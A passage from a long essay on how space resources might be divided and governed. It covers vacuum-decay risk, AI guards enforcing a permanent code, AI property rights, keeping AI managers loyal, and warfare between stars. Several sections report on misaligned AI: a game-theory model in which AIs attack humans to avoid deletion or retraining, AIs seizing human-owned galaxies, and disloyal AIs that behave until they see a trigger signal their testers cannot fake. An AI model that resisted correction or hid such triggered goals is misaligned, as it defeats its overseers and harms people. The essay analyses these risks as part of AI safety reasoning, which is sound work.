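The formula can also mislead when the risks aren't independent. Suppose there is a 25% chance that destroying the universe is physically possible, and that if it is, each settlement has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing it. The average chance per settlement is 1 in 4 billion, so with 250 billion settlements the formula gives near-certainty. The right answer is about 25%, because physics is the same everywhere, and if destruction is possible, some settlement will almost certainly cause it. Forethought makes an exception for such cases in a footnote, and treats racing and suffering as fairly independent from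 one place to the next.

Settlements might also resemble one another in other ways. If they all ran the same AI with the same values under the same conditions, either all of them would cause the disaster or none would, so the chance of a disaster would be p regardless of the number of settlements. If there were 1,000 groups of settlements, with those in each group alike, the chance would be about 1,000 times p.

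The chance that at least one settlement goes wrong is a sensible measure for a disaster that would harm everybody, but much less so for cruelty, which doesn't spread by itself. If p is one in a million, about 250,000 of the Milky Way's 250 billion settlements would become places of terrible suffering, and 99.9999% would not. People who find any suffering on that scale intolerable would still want a guard at every star, but those who weigh it against the good lives elsewhere might worry more that the guards could all go wrong together.

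More settlements make civilisation safer from disasters that stay local. If ten settlements each had an even chance of destroying themselves, the chance of losing all ten would be 1 in 1,024. Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) makes this argument about hostile superintelligence. Some worlds might survive by cutting off communication or giving up modern technology, and with enough settlements, only a minority would need to succeed for humanity to have a long future.

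### The vulnerable universe

The case for one permanent code depends heavily on whether any disaster could spread across a galaxy and beat every defence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly gets devastated by default. Jordan Stone (2025) argues similarly in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that, with billions of settlements and billions of years, somebody will eventually start a disaster that spreads from star to star, perhaps by accident or in a deliberate attempt to end suffering that nobody could stop any other way. Stone would ban interstellar travel until people know how to prevent this.

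Most of the physics in Stone's list is very speculative. Stone gives a 20% chance that strange matter could exist in a form that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Time travel and changes to the constants of nature get 10% each. These are personal guesses by a doctoral student, who also assumes that the list includes fewer than half of the real dangers. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone (2026) puts the chance that any such risk is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day. A commenter on the first essay objects that people could defend themselves against some of these disasters, such as self-replicating machines, and that the others depend on shaky premises about physics.

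Physicists have studied vacuum decay much more than the other exotic possibilities. The vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space, but ours might be only a "false vacuum", like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside. If something pushed a small region out of that state, the region would release enough energy to push its surroundings out too. The resulting bubble would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

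Damon Binder's *Destroying the universe* (2026) puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25%, combining two routes. He thinks there is a 70% chance that the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, allows decay, and about a 15% chance that engineers could then start it, which makes roughly 10%. He also gives an 80% chance that our vacuum is unstable because of quantum gravity, and a 20% chance that someone could exploit this, which makes 16%. He says the last number is what he would guess if forced to.

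The Higgs route would take less than a kilojoule, about a quarter of a food calorie, but that energy would have to form a huge number of Higgs particles converging on one point in a single coordinated wave. Binder can find no reliable way to arrange this. Accelerating the necessary beams might require a machine 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon. Another method, using tiny black holes, would require an accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way with existing techniques. If these were the only methods, a nightwatchman could watch for a few gigantic machines and leave everyone else alone, but nobody knows what a nightwatchman should look for in the case of quantum gravity.

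Experts disagree about all of this. *Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey of 20 physicists, only 19% of those invited. On average they gave a 46% chance that our vacuum is unstable in this way, and a 19% chance that, if so, some technology could set off the decay. Multiplying the averages gives about 9%, but few physicists were close to the average on the second question, where eleven gave 0% and five gave between 90% and 100%. Some of the eleven argued that if a decay could be set off, it would have happened naturally by now. That is good evidence that ordinary particle accelerators are safe, but Binder points out that natural collisions between cosmic rays involve two particles at a time, so they provide little evidence about a machine built to make many collide at once.

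Settlers moving away at nearly the speed of light could stay ahead of a decay bubble that started behind them. But in Binder's model, if each galaxy could set off a decay a million years after people settled it, they would have to travel at more than 99.99% of the speed of light. Slower settlers would lose almost everything. He advises against letting people settle space without controls if anyone can trigger decay.

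There are other possible controls besides nightwatchmen. Stone argues that the danger comes from settlements being powerful, numerous and free to go their own ways, so changing any one of these would reduce it. People could cap how much energy each settlement owns, though somebody would have to enforce the cap. They could send the same AI to every star so that all of them behaved predictably. Or they could live in virtual worlds near home while machines with no plans of their own harvested the stars. Stone also hopes that advanced civilisations will come to agree about morality, at least enough that none wants to destroy the rest. The main attraction of Forethought's nightwatchman design is that it allows much more variety than these options.

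### What the guards could get wrong

The permanent code might be a bad one. Forethought worries that an expansive code would block moral progress, while a minimal one would have loopholes. Its own code sounds minimal, but it includes respect for property, so the superintelligent guards would enforce whatever division of space already existed. If a few people had bought most of the galaxies, the guards would defend their titles for billions of years. A code that British lawmakers wrote in 1750 to protect property would have protected slaveholders' claims to own people. Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever, and wants people to reflect carefully before they finalize the code. The plan therefore requires delaying the first launches, and it would be hard to make everyone wait.

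A bug could be worse than a bad rule, because each guard can overpower everyone around it. If every guard has the same design, one bug affects every settlement. Using several designs would limit the damage, but Forethought notes that each extra design could also be flawed. If each design independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of ten designs had such a flaw would be about 10%.

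| | One design everywhere | Ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the settlements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that some guards are flawed | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all guards are flawed | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Expected share of settlements with a flawed guard | 1% | 1% |

If one unguarded settlement could destroy all the others, a single guard design is nearly ten times safer than ten different ones. If the main danger is that the guards become tyrants, ten designs are much better, since some settlements would almost certainly stay free. Putting three different designs in each settlement, and letting them act only when two agree, might reduce both dangers. If the designs failed independently, the chance that at least two of the three were flawed would be about 0.03%. But designs by the same engineers, or by the same AI, would probably share mistakes, and two sound guards that disagreed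 about a hard case might do nothing while a disaster began.

Settlers would also lose privacy and some self-government. Forethought thinks the guards might have to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system. It compares this with Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices that everyone would wear so that the authorities could watch for dangerous acts, but hopes that monitoring each individual will be unnecessary. Surveillance could also be lighter for offences such as evading galactic taxes, where a few violations do little harm, than for attempts to trigger vacuum decay, which must all be prevented.

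Preventing suffering seems much more intrusive than watching factories. A torturer with digital victims needs only computers, which could look like any others from the outside, so the guard would have to know what people were running on them. Digital people live in computers, so an inspection could amount to reading their minds.

Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with these powers, because technology that finds terrorists can also find political dissidents. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems with a precisely defined remit and prove that the systems keep to it. It says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow code.

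Such a guarantee would be hard to get for the whole code. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets a written specification, but somebody has to write the specification correctly. "Let no fast probe leave without a copy of the guard" might be precise enough to start from, but "Prevent astronomical suffering" is at least as hard to specify as a ban on torture. A guard could use its own judgement in difficult cases, but then the proof would establish little about what it would do. Engineers might find it easier to prove the limits of a guard that controlled only launches and a short list of weapons. Such a guard would also need to monitor much less of people's lives, but it would not stop torture.

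## The case that rules made now will not bind

Waiting periods, equal shares, later rounds and a permanent code all depend on powerful people or AI systems following rules they could break, and sceptics doubt they would. Some think ownership itself won't survive superintelligence. Others think superintelligence will make early space policy irrelevant, or that people know too little to write rules worth keeping.

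### Ownership after superintelligence

A title to a galaxy protects its holder only if everyone else is willing to leave the galaxy alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, doubts that a superintelligence would care about titles. He compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that early claims may not hold whether or not AI is aligned. A misaligned AI would have no reason to honour anyone's property deeds. An AI that cares about humanity would have little reason to let a few early investors keep the galaxies, and might redistribute everything. The essay asks readers to imagine being an AI that could either keep the universe or give it to a less capable species that might later replace you.

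A commenter on the essay describes a possible case in between, in which AI systems keep following their company's published instructions to serve users, obey national law and defer to a board. Policymakers would ask these systems for advice, nobody would find the time to replace the existing economy, and money would keep its value. The commenter thinks a chief executive would struggle to rewrite the instructions secretly in his own favour, because his safety staff would have to cooperate. The commenter says the last two or three safety teams at OpenAI criticised the chief executive, quit and founded competitors.

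Even in this case, shareholders might have little say. Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of a company whose AI becomes superintelligent within six months. The fund can vote at the next annual meeting, but executives and engineers write the AI's instructions before then. Another critic argues that any property rights that survived would depend on the goodwill of those executives, or on the balance of power if the United States and China both had such systems. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the group behind *AI 2040*, people still get rich, but even the richest tycoon ranks below the few people who control the AIs.

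This makes buying shares in an AI company a less reliable way to get a galaxy. It is less of a problem for an equal division, because a government that controlled the AI could order it to honour everyone's claim. But the government would have to be willing to do so, and to remain willing after it stopped needing its citizens' labour.

Humans' share of the world's wealth could also shrink to almost nothing without anyone breaking the law. Suppose AIs may own property and start with 1% of the world's wealth. If AIs earn 50% a year on their investments and humans earn 40%, AIs will own half of everything after about 67 years and 99.99% after 200. People could keep their galaxies by refusing to sell, but they would then rely on the owners of almost everything else to respect that refusal.

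### Space policy before AGI

One participant in a forum debate on space governance argues that working on space law now is pointless if AGI is coming soon. An AI that is far better than humans at science should also be better at law and diplomacy, so it can draft good rules when they are needed. If it is misaligned, or if its arrival locks in today's inequalities, the damage won't be confined to space. Dictatorships, class divisions and military advantages on Earth would be locked in too, and nobody can fix all of those in ten years. The participant concludes that people should work on making AGI go well and leave space law until later.

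The objection is a good reason not to move alignment researchers into space law, but it rests on the assumption that dividing space is a technical problem that a clever enough adviser can solve. Two governments that both want Andromeda may still both want it after excellent advice from an AI. The AI can suggest a split, but what each government will accept depends on what it could get without a deal. Early policy can change what each party could get without one. For example, a treaty that stopped any one company from controlling most of the launchers and solar collectors would leave no company able to dictate terms when superintelligence arrived.

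Early laws also set defaults. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that a law can shape behaviour even though people can break it, because judges, police and soldiers expect one another to enforce it. To change the law, many people must agree on a replacement, which is slow and unlikely to happen spontaneously in an emergency. An existing law can therefore act as a Schelling point, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Governments in a crisis might adopt an old draft treaty on space simply because everyone already knew what was in it. If companies train their AIs to obey national law, as the commenter above expects, those AIs would start with whatever space law was in force at the time.

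A superintelligence might still override all the rules made now. But if there is a 90% chance that early policy will be irrelevant, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to matter. Whether that justifies the work depends on what else the same people could do.

### Too little knowledge to write good rules

One critic of long-range forecasts imagines somebody in 1850 predicting that any country without huge coal reserves would be desperately poor by 2050. A treaty based on that prediction might have divided the world's coal fairly but omitted oil, uranium and sunlight. A treaty that divides the stars might likewise omit whatever turns out to matter most.

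Hanson disagrees, because people know much more physics now than they did in 1850. He thinks it more likely than not that the speed of light limits travel, that thermodynamics limits how much work anyone can do, and that we roughly know the main sources of usable energy. If so, stars will probably still be worth having. But rules written now are more likely to go wrong on questions that physics can't settle, such as whether AIs should count as owners, or whether a person who has merged with a machine is still the person named on the deed.

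Each assumption a forecast depends on also makes it less likely to be right. A forecast of who will own the galaxies may need eight assumptions to hold. If each has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all eight are right is only 17%. Rules designed around that forecast would probably be designed for a future that doesn't happen.

This worry seems to conflict with the other two, because a rule that nobody obeys can't lock in a mistake. A sceptic can reconcile them by supposing that rules last only when they suit whoever is in power. The winners of a race to claim resources would defend first possession for as long as they could, whereas equal shares would lapse as soon as the strong wanted more. Early rules would then give legal protection only to those who had seized resources. That is a reason to be very careful about writing first possession into law,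 even temporarily, and to make any early rule expire unless people renew it.

### Why AIs might leave human property alone

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have selfish reasons to respect human property if they owned property too. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He says the other 49 states could seize all the non-federal property in Alaska, worth roughly $1 trillion, because they could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

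Assadi's main historical example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took farmers' crops and banned private trade. Assadi told the AI researcher Daniel Filan in *48*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, straight after a world war, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.

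The Alaskan example works partly because there is little to gain from seizing Alaska's wealth. Sharing it among all other Americans would give each of them about $3,000, once, and make every property title in the country less secure. If humans divided the reachable universe among themselves before AIs owned any of it, AIs could gain nearly everything by seizing it. Assadi's argument fits that case poorly, because he expects AIs to end up with most property, which would make the human share much less tempting to take. Giving AIs some of the galaxies would make human claims to the rest more secure.

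Filan objects that if humans produced nothing, AIs could take their property and promise to spare every AI that still worked. Assadi replies by imagining weak, medium and strong AIs that work together. The weak AIs will probably be obsolete one day while still owning their savings, which would put them in the same position as the humans, so they would not want to set a precedent for taking property from owners who no longer produce anything. Even the strongest AIs might not take the humans' property, because the weaker ones could strike or demand higher wages.

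Filan suggests that the strongest AIs could break a strike by taking over the strikers' computers and running copies of themselves. Assadi thinks simple jobs may always suit small, cheap AIs, so the strong ones would only have to build more of them. His argument still depends on AIs continuing to become obsolete. At technological maturity, the best design might never be surpassed, and its copies would have much less to fear. Assadi suggests that changing fashions could make even perfectly engineered AIs obsolete, but he calls this very speculative. This gap in the argument is serious for anyone with a claim to a distant galaxy, since AIs might reach technological maturity millions of years before any probe arrives there.

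Humans already take what they want from animals. Filan points out that people don't spare pigs in the hope that AIs will spare humans. Assadi answers that pigs can't take part in an agreement to respect one another's rights, and that most people have never considered how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that other AIs are coming. He also thinks unequal partners can share a legal system. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. But a state protects the man from Amazon, and it isn't clear who would protect humans from AIs.

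Assadi also expects property rights to improve AIs' goals. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building AIs that chose to pay it back. Filan replies that a company able to build such AIs could presumably make its AIs safe in other ways too, so property rights would add little. Assadi sees these rights as a safeguard for later, because AIs' values may drift over many generations even if the first AIs are easy to align.

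He doesn't claim that the safeguard always works, since a single AI that could do everything by itself would have no other owners to worry about. He gives a 5–10% chance to an intelligence explosion that needs better software but no new computers, and this could produce such an AI. In the AXRP interview, he also puts the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at 5–10% with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

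### A model of trade and attack

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, use game theory to argue for similar rights. They start from current law, under which an AI belongs to its maker. A company will want to delete or retrain an AI with the wrong goals, and the AI will want to prevent this. In their model, whose numbers are only illustrative, each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own aims.

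| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that threatens agreements to wait. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might not help. Salib and Goldstein argue that it makes AIs better off only by making humans worse off, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it once it became a burden. Small changes to the assumed payoffs can also make the right useless. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, any concession large enough to keep AIs peaceful would leave humans gaining no more from exploiting AIs than from leaving them alone.

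Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because the victim couldn't go to court afterwards. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each deal adds 3 to each side's total, and they can go on trading until somebody attacks. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking at the start.

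This calculation gives distant gains the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more deals are needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each deal counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. At 0.1%, trading forever is worth 3,000, so attacking yields more however long the trade could last. The fraction d can also represent the chance that something else ends the trade. The 0.06% limit is easy to meet if the sides trade every day, since it comes to about 20% a year. If they make only one deal a year, they must be extraordinarily patient, discounting later gains by less than 0.06% a year.

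Peace also requires trust. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If the whole future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Early law can therefore help, because AI rights that courts had already enforced would give both sides a reason to expect peace.

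### From contracts to galaxies

Salib and Goldstein designed their model for ordinary commerce and for AIs roughly as capable as humans, within a wide margin either way. Owners of galaxies would need its assumptions to hold in much harder conditions.

| What the model needs | What owners of galaxies would need |
| --- | --- |
| AIs can't reliably overpower humanity | The same must be true of the superintelligences that build the probes, or other AIs must defend human owners |
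| Humans have something that AIs want to buy | Owners must have something to sell besides the galaxies |
| Future trade is worth more than a successful attack | Trade with humans must be worth more to AIs than all the galaxies they could seize |
| Both sides are patient, and trade has no fixed end | Trade must stay worthwhile for as long as the titles are meant to last |
| Each side acts as one | No group of AIs may break away and take a distant galaxy for itself |

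The second condition may be the hardest to meet. Salib and Goldstein admit that if humans have nothing left to offer, AIs will again do best by seizing what humans own. Selling resources such as galaxies would therefore keep humans safe only until they ran out of resources to sell.

Salib and Goldstein hope that human labour will keep some value through comparative advantage. An AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to do simple jobs if it could earn more by spending its own time on something else. But this works only while the AI's time is scarce. If running another copy of the AI costs less than feeding a person, nobody will pay that person enough to live on. Even a decent wage would be tiny compared with the value of a galaxy.

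Their criticism of a right not to be deleted also applies to titles. If a human owner does nothing with a distant galaxy, an AI that honours the title gives up the use of a whole galaxy and gets nothing in return. Some owners could offer a better bargain by leasing their galaxies to AIs for a small share of the output. The AIs would then lose little by handing over that share, though they would still gain by keeping it.

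Assadi's argument applies better to galaxy owners because it works even if humans do nothing but collect rent. But it requires other owners to notice a theft and react, which is easy on Earth but very hard when news takes millions of years to arrive. If galaxies are also easy to defend, that helps whoever is already there, and the human owner might never have left Earth.

A partial seizure may be more likely than a total one. Assadi argues that conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. He considers the colonisation of Tasmania the closest case to total expropriation. Settlers there killed many of the inhabitants, and the authorities removed most of the survivors. He attributes the expropriation to a huge technological gap and the lack of any shared legal system, and hopes AIs will join human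 institutions before the gap between AIs and humans gets that wide.

But Assadi accepts that taking part of what people own can benefit those who take it. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to give up hunting for modern farming, which Assadi says would have let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land while settlers took the rest. Assadi considers this economically rational, though not necessarily just. He thinks Andrew Jackson's later decision to break agreements with the Cherokees and other tribes was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it taught tribes further west not to trust the United States.

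People who owned galaxies would be in a similar position to Jefferson's hunters, because they would own far more than they needed to live. AIs could leave each person one star, take the rest, and still look generous to any other owners watching.

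## Whether owners could hold their shares for millions of years

Even if AIs and governments respect people's titles to stars at first, they or their successors would have to keep doing so for longer than any institution has lasted. A probe would need about 2.5 million years just to reach Andromeda, whereas people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. To keep a galaxy that long, an owner needs managers who stay loyal and neighbours who can't take it by force.

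Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could supply the loyal managers. They assume AGI that can do every necessary job at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but their argument doesn't require superintelligence. They claim only that such managers would be feasible if powerful people wanted them, and say much less about whether anyone would want them.

### Storing a goal and copying it

Owners today can leave instructions in a will, but a will covers only the cases its author thought of. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the Bible's writers about dilemmas that new technology has created. With AGI, an owner could store a mind that answers questions, either an emulation of her brain or an AI that had discussed thousands of hard cases with her. If she wanted her galaxy used for music, the stored mind could decide a million years later whether a new art form counted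 as music. This works only if the mind understood her and if her wishes still make sense in a world she never imagined.

The owner also has to copy the mind without mistakes. Suppose a computer regularly compares several copies, each with a 1% chance of being wrong at any given place, and treats the majority as correct. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 comparisons. With 11 copies it is wrong about once in 2.3 billion, and with 21 about once in 30 quadrillion. This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, which is reasonable for faulty memory chips but not for a meteorite that hits a building containing all the copies. Owners would have to spread the copies across Earth, and eventually across space, and replace any they lost.

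Natural disasters seem a small threat to a system like this. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1-in-10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. AI managers should be more likely to survive, because asteroids and supervolcanoes cause global disasters mainly by blocking sunlight for a few years, and machines could run on nuclear power.

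Copying an AI doesn't correct a goal that was wrong from the start. If the AI misunderstood its owner on the first day, all 21 copies share the misunderstanding and vote the same way. The argument therefore depends on solving alignment, though Finnveden and colleagues think a fairly easy version would be enough. The AIs would need only human-level ability, and a ruler without rivals could use slow, expensive methods to check them. The AI's goals wouldn't have to match its maker's exactly, since an AI guard with a slightly odd definition of a weapon of mass destruction could still stop every obvious one. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world.

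### Checking managers against the original

Even a perfect copy has to learn about new stars, technologies and neighbours. Humans don't seem to store their values separately from their habits and beliefs, so their values can shift as they learn. The same may be true of AIs. Error correction can't prevent these shifts because they result from learning rather than hardware faults.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, for hard decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, tell each the facts in a different order, and let them discuss what to do. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. For routine work, the institution could reset its AIs often and have other AIs, which had learned less on the job, watch for anything disastrous.

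A supervisor would still have to tell learning from drift, which may be very hard. For example, an owner might leave a galaxy "for people", and after 100,000 years the manager might decide that a new kind of digital mind counts as people. The original AI might object after reading a short summary, but agree if it heard the whole case. But hearing the whole case would expose it to the same arguments that changed the manager's mind. An institution that feared drift enough could keep its AIs away from such arguments and, in the extreme, stop all philosophy. That would keep the owner's wishes very safe, but it would also prevent her from ever finding out if she was using the galaxy badly.

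Testing could also miss a disloyal AI that behaved perfectly until it saw a signal its testers couldn't fake, such as the prime factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest closely supervising an AI whenever such a signal appears, and reading its internal workings for signs of a hidden goal. Nobody can yet read a whole AI system this way reliably, but the researchers think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually build AIs transparent enough for this.

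They regard the storage and enforcement steps as solid and the alignment and drift steps as less certain, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere. But people with claims to other galaxies can't freeze technology where it is today, because they would then never reach their property.

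### Enforcing a constitution or a treaty

Past regimes have often fallen when soldiers or officials stopped cooperating. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that has no military or economic rival and gives every essential job to loyal AIs, so that neither a strike nor a mutiny could stop it. It would need to prevent anyone else from building weapons that could destroy it or leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, but only if they could corrupt its AIs.

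Such an institution could afford to watch everybody. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain has cost about $10 an hour, so using that much to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, which would cut that to between $15,000 and $300 a year after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might cause problems everywhere at once in a world with centralised power.

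This kind of protection prevents anyone from stealing an owner's galaxy, but only if the institution's constitution protects property. If the constitution lets the ruler take what he wants, the owner can't appeal to anyone or escape.

Two or more powers could instead build AIs to enforce a treaty, but MacAskill says each side would have to verify that all military and police AIs on both sides were loyal to the treaty. One secret factory making disloyal robots might be enough to break it. Distant owners would also need an enforcer on site, such as a nightwatchman, because inspectors' reports would take too long to arrive.

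Rules can also conflict. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that aims to keep power, obey a human population and avoid interfering with that population's beliefs. If a new technology led people to want the institution gone, it would have to give up one of these aims. A code that required AIs both to protect the original owners' titles and to obey the settlers' votes would have the same problem.

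### Rulers who don't die

MacAskill adds several ways for today's people or their values to stay in charge. Rulers could live indefinitely if medicine ended ageing or if they uploaded their minds. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People could also design their successors, choosing the preferences of AIs and perhaps of their own children. Or they could modify themselves, as a religious zealot might to make his faith unshakeable. An owner could use the same technology to make sure she never wanted to sell.

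It isn't clear how much longer people would hold power if ageing ended but nothing else changed. According to 80,000 Hours, Sandberg, one of the two researchers who proposed dismantling Mercury, has been modelling what would happen if the very best and the very worst people could live forever. Finnveden and colleagues report his finding that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, which suggests that most dictators fall for other reasons. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Immortality would presumably do most to keep a ruler in power if they had already made coups and invasions impossible.

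Technology might also stop upsetting the balance of power. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread, and farming probably made societies more hierarchical. At technological maturity, no major inventions would be left to have such effects. Finnveden and colleagues think that this, together with immortality and cheap, reliable alignment, might stabilise the world's values without anyone planning it, as long as no set of values made its holders better at gaining power. But nobody knows how long it would take to run out of major inventions, and until then a new one could make an owner's defences obsolete.

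### Attack and defence between stars

If no single institution rules everywhere, owners would also have to defend their shares against their neighbours. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. He thinks defenders' advantage in space could last indefinitely if it still held at technological maturity.

The basic reason, Sandberg says in 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilisations age* (2023), is that a missile fired at someone on Mars would take months to arrive, giving the target time to move. At greater distances the target would have more time.

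The podcast host Rob Wiblin has described an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each with the best technology that known physics allows. The attacker could open with lasers powered by Dyson swarms, which would give no warning because the first light to reach the defender would be the beam itself. Wiblin puts their combined power at 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow Earth apart in about a millisecond. (He says microseconds, but the job takes about 10³² joules.)

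Astronomers aiming these lasers from Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so they would have to predict the target's position five million years ahead. This is easy for a star but nearly impossible for a habitat with an engine. If a drifting habitat changed its speed by one metre per second, slower than walking pace, after five million years it would be about 1,000 times as far from its expected position as Earth is from the Sun.

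Projectiles travelling at nearly the speed of light could steer towards moving habitats. But defenders might see them coming, and would only have to push them slightly off course because the space around a target is almost entirely empty. Invasion ships would be even easier to stop, because they would have to brake for thousands of years with their exhaust pointing at the defenders, making a surprise attack unlikely.

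An anonymous critic in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* agrees that the defender probably wins but rejects several steps in the argument. The critic is right that the beam from a laser 1,000 kilometres wide would spread out far too much, but the claim that the attacker would need a laser between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ metres wide looks like a mistake. The standard formula, which the critic also uses, gives about 10¹¹ metres for infrared light and a spot 300 kilometres in radius. That is roughly two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun, so a single Dyson swarm could be wide enough.

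The same critic doubts that deflecting projectiles takes little energy, and estimates that deflecting one weighing a billion kilograms would take 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating that projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much. The estimate allows the defender 4,000 seconds from the moment the projectile is one light-hour away, which is too long because the light that reveals it takes 3,600 of those seconds to arrive. With 400 seconds left, a defender would have to push 10 or 20 times as hard, but this would still take tens of thousands of times less energy than the launch.

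Distance probably matters more than any of these details. Wiblin says the defender's advantage grows with distance, so it must be smaller between neighbouring stars. The table shows how old the attacker's information would be when a laser beam hit, and how long a defender would have between seeing a projectile launched and its arrival.

| Distance between attacker and defender | Age of information when the beam hits | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
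| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 8.4 years | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

MacAskill's argument is about star systems, where the case that owners could defend their holdings is much weaker than it is for galaxies. The owner of a single star could have a hostile neighbour four light-years away, although an owner of the whole Milky Way might be safe from Andromeda.

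Military analysts today also tend to think that attackers have the advantage in space. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman argues that advances in military technology, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects help attackers more than defenders. He is writing about operations around Earth, where distances are short and satellites follow predictable orbits. According to Nautilus, Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter have a similar worry about planets, because Earth's gravity would speed up any meteors an enemy launched at it. Both arguments suggest that nearby, predictable targets are hard to protect, but they offer little evidence about war between galaxies.

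A Dyson swarm is a predictable target too, because it has to stay near its star. One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thinks a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be almost impossible to wipe out unless we are very wrong about physics. Wiblin, by contrast, thinks a lone swarm would be an ideal target. He recommends taking the hydrogen out of stars and spreading it among billions of habitats on random orbits. An owner who wanted to keep her stars shining would have to accept that somebody could destroy whatever she built around them, even if nobody could conquer her.

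Unequal shares would weaken defence further. The anonymous critic objects that Millidge assumes two equally strong sides, when one side would usually be stronger. Even if defence took a millionth of the resources that attack did, the owner of one star couldn't hold out against someone with all 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. The attacker would use far more resources than the star was worth, but would have plenty left, and might want to frighten everyone else into obedience. If each person were guaranteed a star, other people would therefore have to help defend it.

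This is all conjecture, since nobody has built these weapons and a single discovery in physics could change the result. But if defence wins, the first allocation would matter much more, because nobody could correct it by force. Wiblin expects the long-run division of the universe to depend almost entirely on a land grab lasting a few million years. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy than by invading another. Defence dominance would also protect a thief who reached a galaxy before its lawful owner. After a galaxy was taken, its stars would change owners only through trade, gifts or a change of heart.

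### Constitutions and lock-in escape velocity

History gives little reason to expect any set of rules to last this long. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 typically last less than 20 years. If half of all constitutions failed every 20 years, the chance of one lasting 1,000 years would be about 1 in 10¹⁵. The risk isn't the same for all of them, since the American Constitution has lasted far longer than most. But even its age is tiny compared with the time it would take to reach Andromeda.

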